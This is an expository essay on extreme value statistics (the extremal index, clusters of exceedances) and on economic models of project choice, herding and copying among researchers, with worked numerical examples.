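The weak condition, D(u_n), restricts dependence between attempts that are far apart. If a gap separates a group of early attempts from a group of later ones, the probability that every attempt in both groups stays at or below u_n must be nearly the product of the two groups' separate probabilities. The error must vanish as n grows, for some gap that is small compared with n. Leadbetter points out that this is much weaker than the usual conditions of this type, because it involves only events in which attempts stay at or below u_n.

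A second condition, D′(u_n), restricts dependence between attempts that are close together. It requires the expected number of pairs of exceedances within n/k attempts of each other to tend to zero as k grows, so exceedances almost never occur close together. If both conditions hold, θ = 1 and the maximum behaves as if the attempts were independent. Leadbetter worked out how the maximum behaves without D′(u_n).

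To derive the exponential form, we cut the sequence into k equal blocks. D(u_n) makes the blocks nearly independent, once we drop a short gap at the end of each. The probability that the whole sequence stays below u_n is then the k-th power of the probability for one block. Each block has τ/k expected exceedances. If ψ(τ) is the limiting probability, then ψ(τ/k) = ψ(τ)^(1/k) for every k, and the only positive, non-increasing functions that satisfy this have the form e^(−θτ).

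By the same argument, θ can't exceed 1. The chance that a block contains an exceedance is at most the expected number of them, τ/k, so ψ(τ) is at least (1 − τ/k)^k, which tends to e^(−τ). Researchers who divide up a list of approaches can be worth more than the same number of independent researchers, but that can't happen here, because success within a short block is too rare for avoiding repeats to help, and D(u_n) rules out lasting coordination between blocks.

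This kind of dependence also leaves the family of the limiting distribution unchanged as long as θ is above zero. A Gumbel limit remains Gumbel and a Fréchet limit remains Fréchet, but the location or scale changes.

### Exceedances in clusters

*Testing the Existence of Clustering in the Extreme Values* (Olmo, 2005) compares several interpretations of θ. O'Brien interprets θ as the probability that an exceedance is the last in its cluster. More precisely, it is the limiting probability that the next r_n attempts after an exceedance all stay below the level, where r_n grows more slowly than n. Leadbetter interprets 1/θ as the mean cluster size.

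These readings agree because every cluster has exactly one last member. If a quarter of all exceedances are the last in their clusters, there is one cluster for every four exceedances. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, derive the mean cluster size by cutting the sequence into blocks of length r and treating all exceedances within a block as one cluster. The expected number in a block that has at least one is

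r·P(X > u) / P(best of the block > u).

For high levels and suitably long blocks, this tends to 1/θ under mild conditions.

The mean cluster size is an average over clusters, not over exceedances. *Invariance properties of limiting point processes and applications to clusters of extremes* (2022) warns against confusing the two. Suppose half of all clusters have one member and half have nine. The mean size is 5 and θ is 0.2, but a randomly chosen exceedance belongs to a cluster with 8.2 members on average, because large clusters contain more exceedances. A historian who starts from famous discoveries and counts the related ones around each would make this mistake and, in this example, estimate θ at 0.12.

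### Examples with different kinds of dependence

**A moving maximum.** Let Z_0, Z_1, … be independent with distribution G, and let X_i = max(Z_(i−1), Z_i). Each attempt is then the better of a new idea and the previous one. The best of X_1, …, X_n is simply the best of the n + 1 values Z_0, …, Z_n, so

P(M_n ≤ x) = G(x)^(n+1) = F(x)^((n+1)/2),

since F = G². Hence θ = 1/2. A very good Z appears in two successive attempts, and exceedances come in pairs. With three terms, as Buriticá and colleagues illustrate, they come in threes and θ = 1/3.

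**A result that fades.** Suppose that follow-up work retains a fraction c of the quality of the last result unless a fresh idea does better:

X_i = max(c·X_(i−1), (1−c)·Z_i).

The Z_i are independent with P(Z ≤ x) = e^(−1/x). If X_(i−1) has this distribution, X_i has it too, because e^(−c/x) · e^(−(1−c)/x) = e^(−1/x). M_n stays at or below x exactly when X_1 does and every later fresh term (1−c)·Z_i does, since a fading result can't rise above a level it was already below. So

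P(M_n ≤ x) = e^(−1/x) · e^(−(n−1)(1−c)/x) = F(x)^(1+(n−1)(1−c)).

For n attempts, the effective number of draws is 1 + (n−1)(1−c), and the extremal index θ is 1 − c. At c = 0.75, a thousand attempts count as about 251 independent draws. Leadbetter credits an equivalent example to de Haan.

In a model by Smith and Weissman, which Olmo uses to test estimators of θ, an underlying value repeats the previous one with probability ψ and is a new draw otherwise. We observe the value with probability η and see zero otherwise. In research terms, each attempt repeats the last idea with probability ψ, and any attempt may fail for unrelated reasons.

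O'Brien's reading gives θ directly. After an exceedance, either a fresh value ends the run, with probability 1 − ψ per step, or a repeat succeeds, with probability ψη. An unsuccessful repeat leaves the matter open for another step. The chance that the run ends before another success is therefore

θ = (1−ψ) / (1−ψ+ψη).

With ψ = 0.9 and η = 0.7, θ is 0.137. If every attempt succeeds (η = 1), θ is 1 − ψ, so repeating the last idea three times out of four gives 0.25. A lower η brings θ closer to 1, but this doesn't help the field, because failures also make good results rarer, which F already reflects.

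**A normal autoregression.** Here each attempt is a weighted sum of the last one and something new:

X_i = φX_(i−1) + √(1−φ²)·Z_i,

with standard normal Z_i. Attempts h steps apart have correlation φ^h. Berman showed that θ = 1 for normal sequences whenever the correlation at distance h, multiplied by ln h, tends to zero. This holds for every φ below 1, so even a correlation of 0.99 between neighbours makes no difference in the limit.

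*Bounding the Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2013) gives a simple reason why M_n still grows like √(2 ln n). If we keep only every k-th attempt, with k large, the remaining attempts are almost independent. Their best is about √(2 ln(n/k)). Since ln(n/k) = ln n − ln k, the ln k term becomes negligible compared with ln n as n grows.

However, the limit is a poor guide for realistic numbers of attempts. If φ = 0.9 and one attempt lands 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, the expected best of a thousand independent draws, the next attempt has a 23% chance of being at least as good. That chance is still 13% after an attempt at five standard deviations, and it falls to 1% only at ten. Among a thousand such attempts, the high ones do cluster, so treating the attempts as independent because θ = 1 would be a mistake.

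The same recursion behaves differently when the Z_i are heavy-tailed. If the noise has a Student distribution, whose tail is a power law with index a equal to its degrees of freedom, Buriticá and colleagues give θ = 1 − |φ|^a for the absolute values of the sequence. At φ = 0.9, θ is 0.34 for a = 4 and 0.19 for a = 2. An exceptional shock pushes several later attempts over the threshold as it fades, but a normal shock is almost never large enough to do this when the threshold is very high. The correlations are the same as in the normal case whenever the variance is finite, so they don't determine θ.

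Such clustering is common in financial series. *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (2026) notes that D′(u_n) fails for many empirical series, including financial ones. Olmo found clusters of both gains and losses in the German DAX share index between 1994 and 2001, with stronger clustering among the losses. Daily returns are almost uncorrelated, so θ would have been 1 if they were normal, and he concludes that they have a heavy tail.

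### When 1/θ is not the mean cluster size

The link between θ and cluster size has exceptions. Smith (1988), in *A counterexample concerning the extremal index*, constructed a sequence with θ = 1/2 in which the limiting clusters all have size one. Abadi, Freitas and Freitas (2018), in *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index*, explain how this can happen and construct more examples. Their sequences mix ordinary behaviour with behaviour that would have θ = 0 on its own, because it produces enormously long clusters.

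Suppose a cluster has m members with probability 1/m and one member otherwise. The mean size is 2 − 1/m. If m grows as the level rises, the mean tends to 2, which gives θ = 1/2. But the probability of a large cluster tends to zero, so in the limiting distribution every cluster has size one and the mean is 1. Abadi and colleagues show that in all these examples 1/θ still equals the limit of the mean cluster sizes, even though it differs from the mean of the limiting distribution.

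This would matter for research if a field had very rare but very productive runs. Someone who sampled only ordinary clusters would miss those runs and could conclude that attempts were nearly independent, even though those few runs had produced a large share of the exceptional results.

θ can also be zero. *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) constructs sequences in which θ is exactly the reciprocal of the mean cluster size, and zero when that mean is infinite. De Haan's example, which Leadbetter reports, is easier to picture. A result loses a fixed amount of quality at each step, not a fixed fraction, until a fresh one overtakes it. The better a result is, the longer it stays above any given bar. If the fresh results have a Fréchet distribution with index 2, M_n grows like √n, while the best of n independent draws with the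 same F would grow like n. The effective number of draws is therefore of order √n. It keeps growing, but as a vanishing fraction of n.

### How much a low index costs

When a positive θ exists, replacing n with nθ gives its effect on the best draw. With an exponential tail, the expected best changes from about β(ln n + 0.577) to about β(ln n + ln θ + 0.577), a shift of β ln θ. With a Pareto tail of index a, the expected best is multiplied by θ^(1/a). Neither the shift nor the factor depends on n once n is large.

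The table compares 1,000 independent draws with 1,000 dependent ones at θ = 0.25. All values are computed, with the dependent draws treated as 250 independent ones.

| Tail of a single draw | Best of 1,000 independent draws | Best of 1,000 draws with θ = 0.25 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | 3.24 | 2.82 | 0.42 lower |
| Exponential (multiples of β) | 7.49 | 6.10 | 1.39 lower |
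| Pareto, a = 10, lowest value 1 | 2.13 | 1.86 | 13% lower |
| Pareto, a = 2, lowest value 1 | 56.1 | 28.0 | 50% lower |

Losing three quarters of the draws halves the best result if the tail is very heavy. It lowers the best result by only 13% at a = 10, which is the lightest Pareto tail in the table and the closest to the econometric estimates that Kortum reports.

The number of records also falls by much less than three quarters. In the model of fading results with c = 0.75, attempt i sets a record with probability 1/(i+3) for i ≥ 2, compared with 1/i for independent attempts. A thousand attempts therefore produce 6.4 records on average, instead of 7.5.

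The two measures can be combined by applying the extremal coefficient across researchers first, then the extremal index across years. Suppose a hundred researchers each make one draw a year for 50 years, and their extremal coefficient is 10. Each year's best has the distribution F(x)^10. If the sequence of yearly bests has an extremal index of 0.25, the best of the whole period has roughly the distribution F(x)^(10 × 50 × 0.25), so the 5,000 draws are equivalent to about 125 independent ones. The calculation must use the index of the yearly bests, which could differ from that of an individual researcher's results, for instance if personal lines of work fade quickly but the field keeps returning to the same ideas.

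### Why progress would come in bursts

In research, a cluster would be a breakthrough and the related results around it. A new instrument or technique makes several good results possible, and they appear close together until the method stops yielding them.

Leadbetter proved that the positions of clusters approach a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. That rate is θτ over the whole sequence instead of τ. *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* describes the waiting times between exceedances. With probability 1 − θ, the next exceedance belongs to the same cluster, and the wait is negligible on the scale of the whole sequence. Otherwise the wait is exponentially distributed, with a mean 1/θ times the average wait between exceedances.

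Suppose a field produces an average of ten results per century above some high bar. If the results are independent, 37% of decades have none. With θ = 0.25, there are 2.5 clusters per century with an average of four results each, and 78% of decades have none, assuming that clusters are short compared with a decade. If cluster sizes also follow a geometric distribution, as they do for fading results, the variance of the number of results per century is seven times its mean, while for independent results the two are equal. A quiet decade is therefore only weak evidence that such a field has run out of good results, and a productive decade is a poor guide to its long-run rate.

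A burst of good results doesn't always bring a burst of improvements in the state of the art. In the model of fading results, the best result in each cluster comes first, so each cluster sets at most one record and the rest is follow-up work. If we reverse the sequence, each result in a cluster improves on the last by a constant factor until the run suddenly ends, so the state of the art rises in several steps within one cluster. Both sequences have the same extremal index θ, because reversing the order of the attempts doesn't change their maximum. The index therefore measures how many separate chances a field has had, but not whether the field uses each one in a single leap or in several steps.

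### An assumption that lasts for decades

Clusters can be hard to recognise. The 14 successes that followed the Barbados sugarcane station's switch to deliberate crosses look like a cluster, but Evenson and Kislev explain them as a move to a better distribution. If they are right, the sequence was not stationary, and the theory of the extremal index doesn't apply to it. Research in general is not stationary, because the number of researchers grows, methods improve, and discoveries change which attempts people make.

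Long-lasting dependence causes a less obvious problem. Suppose everyone in a field relies on the same assumption for its whole history. Attempts fifty years apart then share it as fully as attempts in the same week. No gap makes later attempts independent of earlier ones, so D(u_n) fails. Blocks of the history are no longer separate chances, so the argument that led to e^(−θτ) no longer holds.

For normal draws, Mittal and Ylvisaker worked out in 1975 what happens instead. *The maximum of a strongly correlated Gaussian process* (2026) revisits their results and extends them, and *Asymptotics of maxima of strongly dependent Gaussian processes* (2014) does so for processes in continuous time. The outcome depends on the correlation at distance n multiplied by ln n:

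- if the product tends to zero, Berman's condition holds and the limit is the Gumbel distribution, as for independent draws;
- if it tends to a positive constant μ, the limit is a mixture of Gumbel and normal distributions;
- if it grows without bound while the correlations fade slowly and regularly enough, the limit is a normal distribution.

The common-factor model helps explain why a maximum can be normally distributed. The best draw is √ρ · S plus √(1−ρ) times the largest personal part. With ρ = 0.5 and a thousand attempts, the personal term has a standard deviation of only 0.25, which keeps shrinking as n grows, while the shared term has a standard deviation of 0.71 at any n. In a long search, almost all the remaining uncertainty about the best draw therefore comes from S, which represents luck in the shared assumption.

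The mixed case shows most clearly why no single θ will do. We can reproduce it with a common factor whose correlation is ρ = μ/ln n. For a given value of S, the limit of P(M_n ≤ u_n) is e^(−θ_S·τ), with

θ_S = exp(−μ + √(2μ)·S).

Each possible history therefore has its own index. For a thousand attempts, μ = 1 means a correlation of only about 0.14. At this μ, a field with an average assumption (S = 0) has θ_S = 0.37. If its assumption is one standard deviation worse than average, the field searches as if it had made 9% of its draws. If the assumption is one standard deviation better than average, θ_S is 1.5, and the field does better than it would with the same number of independent draws.

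To get the overall probability, we average e^(−θ_S·τ) over S. The average isn't of the form e^(−θτ), so the index we infer depends on the height of the bar. Numerical integration with μ = 1 gives an index of 0.83 for a bar that independent draws would clear 0.1 times on average, 0.50 for one they would clear once, and 0.19 for one they would clear ten times. Correlated draws therefore count for more when the bar is higher, as in the common-factor model for researchers at one time.

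A study of a single field observes only one value of S. Clusters in the field's record reflect the dependence that remains once the shared assumption is fixed, such as follow-up work on a good result. A field could therefore have an estimated index close to 1 even if its researchers were searching in the wrong place the whole time. Detecting this would require other fields with different assumptions, or researchers who never adopted the assumption.

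Assumptions eventually change, so D(u_n) may hold over a long enough period. Each era would then be one large block, and its good results would form one cluster. But the gap in D(u_n) has to be small compared with the length of the record. If assumptions last about twenty years, two centuries of research contain only ten eras. A limit theorem is not much help with so few, and it would be better to model the eras directly.

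## Why do competing researchers choose similar projects?

Researchers partly determine the correlation ρ in the common-factor model through their choice of projects. A laboratory's results are more correlated with its rivals' if it adopts their technique than if it picks an unusual one. Economists have asked whether self-interested rivals choose projects that are more similar than is best for the search as a whole. Their answers differ, mainly because they make different assumptions about what an unusual project costs and what two firms earn if both succeed.

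The sociologist Robert Merton collected cases in which several people independently made essentially the same discovery, and called them multiples. Any project may fail, so it usually makes sense to have several attempts at a worthwhile problem, and sometimes more than one will succeed. Multiples alone therefore don't prove that research is wasteful, so in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) asked whether competition produces too many of them on average.

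### Two firms on a line of projects

In one model, two firms each choose a research project from a line from 0 to 1. The closer the two projects are, the more correlated their results. The project at the midpoint is the cheapest, and costs rise increasingly fast towards either end, partly because unusual strategies need unusual materials. The firms choose projects at equal distances on either side of the midpoint.

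Let x_1 and x_2 be the quality of the two results. Society uses only the better one, so its benefit is the larger of the two, minus both firms' costs. The firm with the better result receives its full value and the other receives nothing. Since

max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + max(x_1 − x_2, 0),

firm 1 adds only the margin by which it beats firm 2, but it collects the whole of x_1. This gives firms a reason to spend too much on winning. It also distorts their choice of project. If firm 1 moves away from firm 2, firm 2 becomes more likely to succeed when firm 1 fails. Society benefits from this, and so does firm 2, but firm 1 receives nothing for it. Firms therefore move apart less than they should, and Proposition 2 states that competition makes their projects too highly correlated.

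For example, suppose that each firm has a 20% chance of success, that a discovery is worth 100, and that the firms split this value if both succeed. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.5, both succeed 12% of the time and at least one succeeds 28% of the time. If one firm switches to an independent project with the same chance of success, these figures become 4% and 36%. The effective number of draws rises from about 1.5 to 2, and the expected value of the research rises by 8. Each firm gets 4 of this increase. If the independent project costs 6 more, the firm won't switch, although society would gain 2 if it did.

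The equal split doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If a move changes only the correlation and leaves the firms interchangeable, each can expect half of the best result, so the firm that moves receives half of any improvement. This is true for any tail with a finite mean. Dasgupta and Maskin's narrower proof requires firms to be indifferent to risk and very good results to be as common as very bad ones, which excludes exponential and Pareto tails.

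Proposition 3 gives the same conclusion for research that either succeeds or fails. Here all projects cost the same, but unusual ones succeed less often, and no project has a 50% chance of success. The firms may dislike risk, and the winner need not capture the full social value. If we set the payoff of a firm that succeeds alone to 1 and that of a firm that succeeds together with its rival to s, its expected payoff is

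P(it succeeds) − (1−s) · P(both succeed).

Society's benefit is proportional to

P(firm 1 succeeds) + P(firm 2 succeeds) − P(both succeed).

When both firms succeed, the second success adds nothing for society, but each firm still keeps a share s of the prize and so loses only 1 − s of it. Firms therefore sacrifice too little of their own chance of success to avoid overlapping. If both are equally likely to be first and the first takes everything, s is 0.5 on average. If two successful firms would compete away all their profits, s is 0 and the distortion disappears.

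A firm gains more by leaving a shared approach when more than two firms use it. Suppose n firms use exactly the same approach, so they succeed or fail together and share the prize equally. The first to switch to an equally promising independent approach receives a fraction 1 − 1/n of the resulting social gain, which is 50% for two firms and 90% for ten.

### When an unusual project costs nothing extra

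In *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (1986), published a year before Dasgupta and Maskin's paper, Bhattacharya and Mookherjee analysed a similar winner-takes-all race and found that neither society nor firms have any preference for correlation as such. In a 1984 working paper of the same title, firms divide their effort among "knowledge bases", and this division determines both how risky their research is and how closely it resembles their rivals'.

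The two results are compatible. As Dasgupta and Maskin explain, if moving apart lowers the correlation and changes nothing else, it benefits the firm as well as society. The firm receives only part of the gain, but that is enough when the move is free, so the firms go to opposite ends of the line. In the numerical example, a firm will choose the independent project if it costs less than 4 extra, but the project is worth choosing for society if it costs less than 8 extra. Competition therefore leads to the wrong choice only when the extra cost is between 4 and 8.

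Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". That is a strong claim to base on a model that assumes unusual projects are more expensive or less likely to succeed. The assumption seems reasonable for a field with costly shared equipment, where anyone who doesn't use the standard method has to build their own, but it is less obvious for a mathematician choosing between two lines of proof.

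### Competition after the discovery

*The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) studies how changes in competition affect the variety of research. In its model, several identical firms can each develop as many approaches to an innovation as they like. Only one approach will work, and each is equally likely to be the right one, but some cost more to develop than others. Every firm that developed the right approach gets the innovation, and firms without it can no longer compete. In equilibrium, fewer firms develop the more expensive approaches.

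Suppose there are three firms and a hundred approaches, each with a 1% chance of being right. If only one firm innovates successfully, it earns 1,000. If two do, each earns 300 under mild competition and 100 under tough competition. If all three do, each earns 150 under mild competition and 50 under tough competition. If none do, each earns 100 under mild competition and 20 under tough competition. Based on these profits, the table shows the expected gain from developing one more approach.

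| Other firms already developing the approach | Gain under mild competition | Gain under tough competition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| One | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Two | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A firm develops an approach if the gain exceeds the cost. Under mild competition, at least one firm develops every approach that costs less than 9, and at least two develop those that cost less than 3. Tough competition raises the first limit to 9.8 and lowers the second to 1. Variety increases because firms have less to lose by abandoning the old technology, and duplication falls because firms that share the new one earn less from it. This agrees with Letina's general result that more intense competition has both effects.

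A merger gives the remaining firms less reason to try expensive approaches, because they earn more from the old technology. It also reduces duplication, because fewer firms are left to try the same approach. This result depends on the kind of choice firms face. In *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios*, Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar (2019) study firms that divide their effort between two projects of different profitability, and find that a merger moves investment from the more profitable project to the less profitable one.

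Letina compares one market with another, while Dasgupta and Maskin compare a market with the social optimum, so their conclusions are compatible even though they look opposite. Tougher competition between successful firms corresponds to a lower s in Dasgupta and Maskin's success-or-failure model, which also leads firms to choose less similar projects. Letina even finds that firms in markets for identical products generally invest in too little variety. It is less clear whether these firms duplicate each other's research too much, because customers pay lower prices when several firms have the innovation.

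In some models, firms diversify too much. According to *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, this can happen if firms can pre-empt rivals along particular research paths, because a firm may then develop an approach to keep others out. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, both firms choose at the same time, so neither can pre-empt the other.

Researchers can also duplicate each other's work too much when they are all trying something new. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation*, model two firms choosing between a traditional and an innovative method. With patent protection, if one firm is better able to exploit a good innovative method, the firms duplicate too much work on that method.

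### Crowding into the best problems

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) assumes that innovators receive the full social value of their discoveries, and still finds that too many of them choose to work on the problems with the highest returns.

One model has two researchers, two periods and two problems, worth 3 and 1. A researcher working alone solves a problem with probability 3/8 per period, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. In the first period, the expected value is 1.5 whether both work on the better problem or each takes a different one. But the better problem is still unsolved in the second period with probability 5/8 if they split up, and only 1/2 if they don't. Over both periods, the expected value is therefore 2.55 if they split up at the start and 2.50 if they both start on the better problem. However, if one researcher starts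 on the better problem, the other can expect 1.25 over both periods from joining in and only 0.90 from taking the other problem, so both start on the better one.

When there are many researchers, they join the problems with the highest average reward until that average is the same on every problem. Total value would be highest if the last researcher to join each problem added the same amount. These outcomes differ because a newcomer takes part of the expected reward from those already working on the problem. In standard models of patent races, this effect is proportionally larger for crowded problems, so valuable problems attract too many researchers.

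Researchers also ignore two harms to others. When one of them solves a problem, everyone else working on it has to spend resources switching to another. A good problem left unsolved is still valuable next year, but a researcher can't reserve it. Over time, competition uses up the good problems too quickly, and the problems that remain open are worse than they would be under the best allocation. Hopenhayn and Squintani attribute this to the lack of property rights over open problems, since patents protect only solutions.

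Using estimates of patent values, they calculate that competition achieves 28% of the best possible value when each switch costs 1 million, and 17% as the cost approaches zero. But if switching is completely free and the set of problems is fixed, nothing is lost in their model, because everyone can work on the best problem and then move to the next. Because the result changes so sharply between a tiny cost and none, the calculation is much better evidence for the direction of the distortion than for its size.

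Researchers can crowd into one problem without their draws being correlated. In the standard version of the model, researchers working on the same problem succeed or fail independently, and effort is wasted because only the first solution counts. A field could therefore have too many people working on its most fashionable question even if they try very different approaches.

### Well-informed scientists in proven fields

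Mandler (2011), in *Maximizing the value of science*, shows that scientists can herd even if they never duplicate one another's work. In the model, scientists choose projects one after another, know all earlier results, and want their own project to be as valuable as possible. The value of a field's first project is uncertain, and a success makes the projects that follow it more promising. Mandler assumes that first projects have an average value of zero. Once a field has turned out well, its next project therefore looks better than starting a new field, and everyone chooses to work in that field.

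Opening a new field would often be better for science. If the new field disappoints, later scientists can return to the old one, so the loss is limited to a single project. If it succeeds, they can all benefit. In the simplest version of Mandler's model, all projects in a field have the same value. Suppose the values of fields are normally distributed and the best field found so far lies one standard deviation above the mean. Opening another field is then better for science if at least 13 scientists will follow. If the best field lies two standard deviations above the mean, at least 236 must follow. These figures are computed from Mandler's condition. But no scientist in his model would open the new field, however many would follow, because the benefit goes to others.

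In this version, half of all new fields have positive value, and scientists stop opening new fields once they find one that does, so they try two on average. Even if a thousand scientists complete a thousand different projects, they have made only about two independent draws from the distribution of fields.

New fields have a second advantage if they can lead to several lines of work, since scientists can turn to another line if one fails. Mandler finds that this advantage alone can result in scientists opening too few new fields, even when new fields are no riskier than existing ones. Rewarding scientists for citations may help, because the founder of a field gets credit for later work in it. But it may also have no effect, or lead scientists to open too many fields.

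Mandler's result on risk seems to conflict with Dasgupta and Maskin, who find that winner-takes-all prizes often encourage excessive risk. They study a single race, in which a firm that takes more risk can win prizes from its rival. Mandler studies a long series of projects, in which later scientists can continue the successes and abandon the failures, so extra risk benefits them.

Poor communication can therefore be useful. In Mandler's model, scientists work in separate countries that can't build on one another's results, so those without a good field of their own have to open new ones. Removing the barriers never increases the number of new fields opened in the next round, and sometimes reduces it. It can also lower the total expected value of research.

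Mandler's historical example is particle physics. By the late 1960s, most particle physicists had rejected quantum field theory in favour of a fashionable alternative, the bootstrap model. A Soviet group, cut off from much of this discussion, kept working on gauge fields, which later became the basis of the standard model's account of three fundamental forces. In an article for LSE Business Review, he suggests that the standard model might have taken longer to develop if Soviet physicists had known more about Western work.

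This is one case, selected because the isolated group turned out to be right. Isolated groups that spent decades on a wrong theory would be less likely to appear in histories of physics. The example shows that isolation can preserve a useful line of research, but we would need to know about the failures to judge how often it does.

### Following choices without seeing the evidence

In 1992 Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, described another way herding can arise, now known as an information cascade. In their models, people have private evidence and can see what others chose, but not why. Mandler's scientists, by contrast, all share the same information.

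Suppose only one of two methods, A and B, works, and each researcher has a private clue that is right two times out of three. They choose in turn, seeing the earlier choices, and follow their own clue if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two choose A, the third chooses A even if their own clue favours B, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth researcher therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after that.

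Two successive clues both point to the right method with probability 4/9 and to the wrong one with probability 1/9. Otherwise they cancel and the process starts again. The group therefore settles on the wrong method 20% of the time, after revealing only 3.6 clues on average. If a thousand researchers had published their clues instead, the majority of clues would almost never point to the wrong method.

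Competition for a prize can prevent such a cascade. Suppose those who choose the right method share the prize equally, and the third researcher is the last to choose. If the first two chose A and the third has a clue that favours B, the third still thinks A is right with probability 2/3. But the prize for A would be split three ways, so choosing A is worth 2/9 of the prize on average. Choosing B is worth 1/3, because the third researcher would not have to share, so this researcher would choose B. Cascades are therefore more likely when researchers lose little by making the same choice as others, such as when they choose which software to use or which theory to take for granted.

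### When to expect herding

Together, the models suggest that herding has different causes in small and large fields. When only two or three researchers compete, each may stay close to the others because they would receive only part of the benefit of moving away. In a large field where everyone uses the same approach, the first to leave would receive almost the whole benefit. If nobody leaves, it is more likely that the alternatives are expensive, that researchers all believe they won't work, or that most of the benefit would come from follow-up work by others.

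Faster communication could increase or reduce herding, depending on what researchers communicate. A cascade can start when researchers learn what others chose but not why, and publishing the evidence behind those choices, including failed experiments, can prevent it. News of a success can draw people out of poor fields, but in Mandler's model it also stops them from looking for better ones. Researchers who share everything immediately should therefore make fewer mistakes about known methods but also try fewer new ones.

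Rewards also affect which projects researchers choose. If the second team to make a discovery received full credit, s would be 1 and researchers would have no reason to avoid overlap. Giving all the credit to the first team reduces s to about 0.5, which encourages some variety but less than would be best for society. Neither rule solves Mandler's problem, because he assumes that no two scientists carry out the same project. In his model, scientists are more willing to open new fields if they can keep some of the follow-up work for themselves, for example by delaying publication.

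None of these models predicts how large ρ should be. Most of them also assume that researchers have the same abilities and agree about which projects are promising. Real researchers often disagree, and those who trust their own judgement may work on something their colleagues consider hopeless. Researchers should therefore choose the most similar projects in fields where training and shared evidence have removed such disagreements, even if nobody copies anyone else.

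## What does copying cost, and what does it gain?

A researcher who copies a colleague gives up the chance of finding something the colleague missed, but starts from a result that already works. Models of correlated draws mostly capture the loss, because their draws never build on earlier ones. A small search problem shows how large the loss can be, and experiments with groups of people suggest when the gain outweighs it.

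### Eight searchers and sixteen boxes

Nakajima (2026), an investor, sets out the problem in a preprint, *The Shared Discovery Paradox*. One of sixteen boxes contains a prize. Each of eight searchers receives a private clue, which has a 20% chance of pointing to the right box and a 5.3% chance of pointing to each of the fifteen wrong ones. The searchers each open one box at the same time, and the group succeeds if anyone opens the right one.

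If all eight follow their own clues, the group fails only when every clue is wrong. Its chance of success is therefore 1 − 0.8^8, or 83.2%.

Now suppose the searchers pool their clues and all open the box that the most clues point to, breaking ties at random. That box is right 38.3% of the time, almost twice as often as a single clue, so each searcher makes a better choice. But the group now opens only one box, so its chance of success is also 38.3%. By the definition that matches probabilities, the eight searchers are now equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The group would do better to ignore the clues and open eight different boxes, which would succeed half the time.

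A coordinator can use the pooled clues without this loss. If the coordinator sends one searcher to each of the eight most likely boxes, the group succeeds 85.9% of the time. Seven coordinated searchers succeed 83.6% of the time, slightly more often than eight who follow their own clues. The loss therefore comes from everyone acting on the pooled clues in the same way, not from the pooling itself.

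A little conformity doesn't help either. At least one searcher's own clue already points to the most popular box, so anyone else who switches to it adds no new box and may leave another unopened. The first searcher to defer lowers the group's chance of success from 83.2% to 79.1%, and each additional one lowers it further.

How much the group loses by following its consensus depends on the strength of the evidence. Nakajima lets the numbers of boxes and searchers grow in proportion while the right box receives only about two clues on average. Some wrong box then almost always gets more clues by luck, and the group's success rate falls towards zero, while searchers who follow their own clues succeed about 85% of the time. But if each clue stays 20% accurate as the numbers grow, the right box eventually gets the most clues and the consensus is almost always right. A group therefore loses most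 by following its consensus when there is little evidence for the best candidate, as at the frontier of a science.

### Copying a common source

Researchers can lose independence without meeting to agree on a best guess, for instance by reading the same review article or asking the same AI model. In Nakajima's extension of the model, each searcher copies one common clue with probability c and otherwise receives their own. The common clue is as accurate as any other.

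If K of the N searchers copy, the group has N − K separate clues plus the common one. The effective number of independent draws is therefore N − K + 1 when K is at least 1, and N when nobody copies. For example, if five of the eight copy, the group has four independent clues.

The table gives Nakajima's success rates, together with the average number of independent clues, computed from this formula.

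| Copying probability c | Independent clues, on average | Success if all follow the clue they hold | Success with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 83.2% | 85.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 65.5% | 76.8% |
| 0.95 | 1.4 | 26.2% | 59.8% |

For a large field, the effective number is close to N(1 − c), so it falls linearly as copying increases. At c = 0.5, it is about half of N, whether there are a thousand researchers or ten thousand. Nakajima shows that the successes of any two searchers have correlation c², which is 0.25 here. In the common-factor model with ρ = 0.25, a thousand researchers have the same expected best draw as about 240 independent ones, and ten thousand have the same as about 1,400. The effective number therefore falls from 24% of N to 14% as the field grows.

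The models differ because a searcher in Nakajima's model either copies outright or has a completely independent clue, whereas in the common-factor model every draw includes the shared part. The linear count is probably too high for most research fields, since even people who ignore the leading result may have learned from the same textbooks as everyone else.

Copying also makes agreement harder to interpret. Suppose c = 0.4, six searchers name one box, and the other two both name another. The box with two votes is 22% more likely to contain the prize than the box with six, because all six votes may come from the common clue. In that case they count as one piece of evidence, while the other two votes count as two. This matters less if the group can open several boxes, and in Nakajima's calculations counting votes loses nothing once the group can open three or more.

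A coordinator becomes more valuable as copying increases, because more searchers duplicate one another and could open other boxes instead. The gain from having one rises from 2.7 percentage points without copying to 33.6 at c = 0.95. Competition for the prize only partly replaces a coordinator. If independent searchers see the pooled clues, choose for themselves and split the prize, they succeed 59.9% of the time when all use the same strategy, because they still crowd into the most likely boxes.

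### Building on the best result so far

In this model, opening a box never improves the next attempt, so copying can only do harm. Most research is different, because new results usually build on old ones.

Suppose that ten researchers make ten attempts each, and that every attempt improves on its starting point by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 1. If all of them build only on their own results, each reaches 10 on average, and the best of them averages about 15.4. If everyone instead starts each round from the best result of the round before, each round adds the expected best of ten draws, which is 2.93. After ten rounds the field averages 29.3, nearly twice the best result without copying. If no attempt could build on an earlier one, the best of the hundred would average 5.19.

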